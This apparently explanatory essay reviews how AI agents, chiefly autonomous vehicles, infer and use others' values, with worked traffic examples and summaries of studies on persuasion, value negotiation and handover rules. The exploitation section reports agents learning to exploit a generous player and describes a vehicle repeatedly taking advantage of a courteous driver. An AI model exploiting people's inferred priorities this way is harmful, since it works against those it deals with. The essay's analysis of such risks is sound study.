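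The observer learns more if the driver could safely go first but gives way. Suppose the observer has already stopped, and the driver stops too and flashes her lights. If each vehicle would gain 1 from going first, she must have an angle of at least 45°. If three cars are queuing behind the observer and each would also gain 1, she gives up 1 so that others gain 4, which requires an angle of only 14°. Several such choices with queues of different lengths could narrow down her orientation.

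A single angle is quick to estimate and easy to use, but it leaves out most of what drivers care about. Sarkar and colleagues' safety and progress scores both describe outcomes for the driver herself, so they leave out how she weighs other people's outcomes against her own. Tzeng used orientation in earlier work on agents' decisions, then moved to values with her colleagues because values cover more motives. An observer in traffic could combine the two, using weights on safety and progress for each vehicle and an angle for how its driver trades her own total against the observer's.

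### Acting on all the possibilities

Suppose the observer at the narrowing road is 80% sure that the other driver is courteous. If it acts on its best guess, it treats her as courteous and goes, expecting to gain 1. But if courteous drivers always yield and others never do, its expected payoff from going is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2. Waiting is better, because going is worthwhile only if the chance that she yields is more than 10/11.

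An observer can be sure that a driver is courteous and still be unsure that she will yield. If courteous drivers yield 98% of the time and others 50%, then 80% confidence in her courtesy means an 88% chance that she yields. That is too low for the observer to go, which would take at least 85% confidence in her courtesy, or about a 91% chance that she yields. If even courteous drivers yielded only 90% of the time, complete confidence in her courtesy wouldn't be enough.

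The observer should therefore keep the whole posterior distribution and average each action's result over all the priorities the driver might have. The same posterior can justify different actions when the stakes change. If both vehicles were crawling and the penalty for a misjudgement were only 1, the observer would need only a 50% chance that the other driver yields, so 80% would be more than enough.

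Keeping the posterior also lets the observer work out when to wait for more evidence. Suppose that the observer can slow down briefly to see whether the other driver brakes, which lowers its payoff by 0.1. By then, 95% of drivers who are going to yield have visibly braked, compared with 2% of the others. If there is an 80% chance that she will yield and the observer goes only when it sees her brake, its expected payoff is 0.8 × 0.95 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.02 × 10 − 0.1 = 0.62, which is much better than going at once or simply waiting.

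However, slowing down also affects the other driver, who may take it as a sign that the observer is about to yield, and so go herself. If this reduced the chance of her yielding to 50%, the plan would be worth only about 0.28. It would still be better than waiting, but an observer that ignored its own influence would have overestimated the benefit by more than a factor of two.

### Offering reasons that fit the other agent's values

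Agents that can communicate can also use what they know of each other's values to explain themselves. Tzeng and colleagues simulate this with a framework called Exanna. In their scenario, 200 agents move between homes, offices, parties, a park and a hospital during a pandemic, and decide whether to wear a mask. Half care only about health and half only about freedom, which here means following their own preferences.

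An agent that meets another gives a reason for its choice, based on rules it has learned from experience. One such rule is that a mask is unnecessary with a colleague when there is no risk of infection. Before giving the reason, the agent removes any private fact that is unrelated to both agents' values. For example, someone with eczema who isn't wearing a mask can tell a health-conscious colleague that the risk is low without mentioning her skin. The listener adds the information to its own beliefs and works out what it would do in the speaker's place. It accepts the reason if it would do the same.

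The researchers compared this with one society where agents shared everything they knew and another where they shared their full rules. Each simulation ran ten times for 30,000 steps.

| | Share everything | Share rules | Exanna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons accepted | 58% | 58% | 60% |
| Average payoff, from -3 to 3 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Private information withheld | 0% | almost 0% | 25% |
| Departure from own goals, from 0 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

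The clearest benefit is privacy, since agents withheld a quarter of their private information without having fewer reasons accepted. Acceptance improved by only two percentage points. Tzeng and colleagues call this a large effect, but it is large only relative to the very small variation between runs. The paper also prints identical effect sizes for acceptance and average payoff, so at least one set is probably a mistake.

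Better persuasion explains only part of the higher payoff. Exanna agents initially received more disapproval than agents in the other two societies, then learned to depart from their own goals when others rejected their reasons. For example, only they developed a norm of wearing a mask when meeting a freedom-loving colleague at the hospital.

The simulated agents didn't have to infer anyone's values, because they could see which type of agent they were talking to. A real agent might get this wrong. If a freedom-loving speaker mistook a health-conscious listener for another freedom lover, it would leave out the infection risk, the fact most likely to persuade that listener. When an agent isn't sure what its listener values, it should include reasons that would persuade each likely type of listener, even though this means giving up some privacy.

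### Negotiating shared priorities

Agents that will deal with each other repeatedly may prefer to agree on priorities in advance. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this without a central authority. Each agent starts with its own value weights and ratings of how far each option promotes each value. It also sets limits on how much another agent's weights and ratings can differ from its own before it stops negotiating with that agent.

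At each step, an agent moves a little towards the agents it is connected to and a little back towards its own original position. It drops connections to agents that are now too far away and can make new ones. Eventually the agents separate into groups, and everyone in a group has the same weights and ratings. If agent i originally gave value j a weight of ωᵢⱼ, its satisfaction with agreed weights ω is

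u = −Σ [(ωⱼ − ωᵢⱼ) / (1 − ωᵢⱼ)]²,

and each group settles on the weights that give its members the highest total satisfaction. The denominator makes agents more reluctant to compromise on values that they weight heavily.

Suppose two delivery firms sharing a depot negotiate weights for efficiency and sustainability. The first starts with 0.8 for efficiency and 0.2 for sustainability, and the second with 0.5 for each. They agree on 0.73 for efficiency, which is much closer to the first firm's position because its weights are more extreme. This creates an incentive to exaggerate. If the second firm claimed weights of 0.2 and 0.8, they would agree on 0.50 for efficiency, which is the weight it actually wants.

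The limits provide some protection against this. The distance between the firms' honest weights is 0.42, but the exaggeration raises it to 0.85. If the first firm's limit were 0.6, the exaggeration would make the negotiations break down. The second firm could still claim weights of 0.4 and 0.6 without causing a breakdown, which would lower the agreed weight from 0.73 to 0.70.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on estimated value systems for 876 participants in the Dutch energy survey that Liscio and colleagues had used. They set everyone's limits at a quartile of the distances between participants, or at the maximum distance. The strictest limits produced 45 groups, many with only one member, and progressively looser limits produced eight, three and one. The researchers consider eight groups the best compromise. Of these, one ranked supplying sustainable energy to the whole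 country as its first choice, and another ranked it last.

They also applied the method to average views on religion, divorce and same-sex parenting in 36 European countries. The strictest limits gave 11 groups, and the next strictest gave two. One of the two was mainly Eastern European countries plus Italy and Portugal and put more weight on religion, while the other was mostly Western European and more permissive. In both studies, several agreements generally left participants better off than a single consensus from an earlier method.

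That result follows partly from group size, because people in smaller groups have to compromise less. With 876 groups of one, everyone would be perfectly satisfied without any agreement. Separate agreements are useful when groups can act separately, for example if different parts of a municipality can adopt different energy policies. They don't help when members of different groups conflict, for example when two cars have to use the same gap or two firms want the same loading slot.

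### Limiting what a vehicle may decide alone

An autonomous vehicle that can infer others' priorities still needs rules for when it may act on those inferences. Engineers already specify the conditions in which an autonomous vehicle can drive safely, called its operational design domain. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding value-aligned operational design domains. Each lists the goals the vehicle may trade off by itself, how they rank, and the conditions for entering, staying in and leaving the domain.

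In their example, a vehicle on a highway may decide how to balance lower emissions, shorter travel time and smoother traffic. It can enter the domain only if it doesn't plan to leave the highway within 60 seconds. The driver has said that the trip may take up to 20% longer than necessary. If the vehicle is 85% confident that the trip will exceed this limit, it asks the driver what to do. If it is 70% confident that it must leave the highway within 30 seconds, it hands over control.

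Rakow and colleagues don't explain how to choose these percentages, but the choice should depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. A threshold of 70% makes sense if an unnecessary handover is about 2.3 times as bad as a missed one, and 85% makes sense if an unnecessary question is about 5.7 times as bad as failing to ask. Both ratios seem high if a missed handover could be dangerous. At the narrowing road, where the penalty is 10 for wrongly going first and 1 for waiting needlessly, the vehicle should give up going first once there is a 9% chance that the other driver won't yield.

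A human driver can't take over safely with only a second's notice, so the vehicle has to estimate the last moment when the driver's decision would still be useful, explain the conflict to her, and prepare a fallback manoeuvre in case she doesn't respond. A vehicle approaching a narrow gap should therefore already have permission to wait, and should ask for guidance about a whole stretch of road before entering it.

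Some conflicts don't need a handover because they exist only in the agents' beliefs. If each vehicle expects the other to insist on going first, both stop, although either could have gone. Rakow and colleagues suggest changing what a vehicle believes, what it can do, or what it is trying to achieve. In their example, a vehicle doesn't notice that it makes cyclists uncomfortable by overtaking them too closely. Its designers could enable it to recognise discomfort, prevent it from overtaking closely, or lower the priority it gives to travel time.

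The proposal is a design concept, and Rakow and colleagues report no tests of it. They also leave open how often a vehicle may override a value before it counts as misaligned. One possible standard they mention is that the vehicle should put the environment ahead of efficiency for more than half the distance travelled.

### Exploiting an agent by knowing what it wants

Information about another agent's priorities can help an observer to take advantage of it. Rossi, in *Opponent Modelling using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis, trains an agent to do either. The agent infers the other player's reward function from past games and then learns from a combined reward,

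r = environment's reward + β × other player's inferred reward.

A positive β should make it help the other player, and a negative β should make it work against them.

One test used a version of the Centipede game, in which two players share a growing sum of money over six rounds. In each round, both choose at the same time whether to pass or to take the larger share, which ends the game. If both pass in the last round, each gets 6, but if only one takes, that player gets 7 and the other gets 5. Against a player that always passed, an agent with no information about the other's rewards learned to take in the last round. With β = 5, the agent's average reward was about 6, the same as it would get by always passing. With β = −2.7, it learned to take slightly sooner, but its behaviour was less stable and it earned no more in the end.

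Inferring the other player's rewards therefore improved cooperation more than exploitation. This isn't very reassuring, because the ordinary agent had already learned to exploit a generous player without inferring anything, which left little room for inference to make exploitation more effective.

A positive β also does not ensure that an agent will help the other. In a second game, where two agents collected apples on a four-by-four grid, a positive β made the agent compete, because it learned to value being where the other agent found apples. With β = 1.5, its most common stable strategy was to take one of the apples on the other agent's side. To help another agent, an observer has to value what happens to that agent, not just want the same things for itself.

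At the narrowing road, an observer that meets the same courteous driver every morning could learn that she yields and go first every time. A rule could prevent this by requiring that the driver be no worse off than if the observer knew nothing about her. If strangers there each go first about half the time, the observer should let her go first about half the time too. A value-aligned domain could include this rule, and an auditor could use a record of the encounters to check whether the observer followed it.

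Exploitation may also destroy the courtesy it depends on. Suppose the driver gets tired of waiting and starts yielding on only 80% of mornings. An observer that keeps going first then loses an average of 1.2 each time instead of gaining 1. But a driver who meets a different vehicle from the same fleet every day may never work out what is happening, so this risk is weak protection against exploitation by large operators.

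### Privacy

People may not want others to know their priorities, even if all their behaviour is public. A record of someone's trips could suggest how religious they are or how worried about their health. Exanna's privacy score counts only the facts an agent includes in its reasons, not what a listener could infer from its choice to wear a mask. The framework also needs the listener's values to determine what to withhold, so protecting one agent's privacy requires information about the other.

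Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues argue that decentralised methods protect privacy because no central server stores everyone's data. But each agent still sends its current weights and ratings to every agent it is connected to, and in the experiments any agent could connect to any other. In a large group, this could reveal more information to more people than a well-protected server would.

A better reply to the objection is to infer less. To pass through a gap, a vehicle needs to estimate the probability that the other driver will yield, not her views on tradition. It can delete that estimate once she has gone by. The drawback is that the vehicle has to start from its general prior the next time they meet, so it can never learn that she is usually courteous but was in a hurry that day. Where agents interact regularly, the observed agent could decide whether the benefit of being better understood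 justifies letting the observer keep its estimates.

### Changing the behaviour that the observer is trying to read

Some agents misrepresent their priorities when they know others are watching, but an observer can distort the evidence even when everyone is honest. Suppose an autonomous vehicle is so cautious that it yields 99% of the time, and other drivers have learned to expect this. A selfish driver goes if she is more than 91% sure that the vehicle will yield, and a driver who gives both vehicles' interests equal weight goes if she is more than 95% sure. Both therefore go first every time. If the vehicle's model doesn't account for its reputation for yielding, it will conclude that nearly everyone is inconsiderate. It may then become even more cautious, which would make other drivers more confident that it will yield.

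The vehicle can avoid this by including other drivers' expectations of it in its choice model. It would then infer almost nothing about a driver's priorities from her going first in front of a vehicle that always yields. It could also look at how she treats other road users, such as a cyclist who might not give way, because that behaviour doesn't depend on what she expects of the vehicle.

The vehicle could get more evidence by varying its own behaviour, but it shouldn't experiment by driving at people who might not stop. It is safer to stop well before the gap and see who waves it through. Some drivers will go first just because a stationary vehicle looks as if it is waiting for them, so the vehicle should treat only offers to let it pass as strong evidence.
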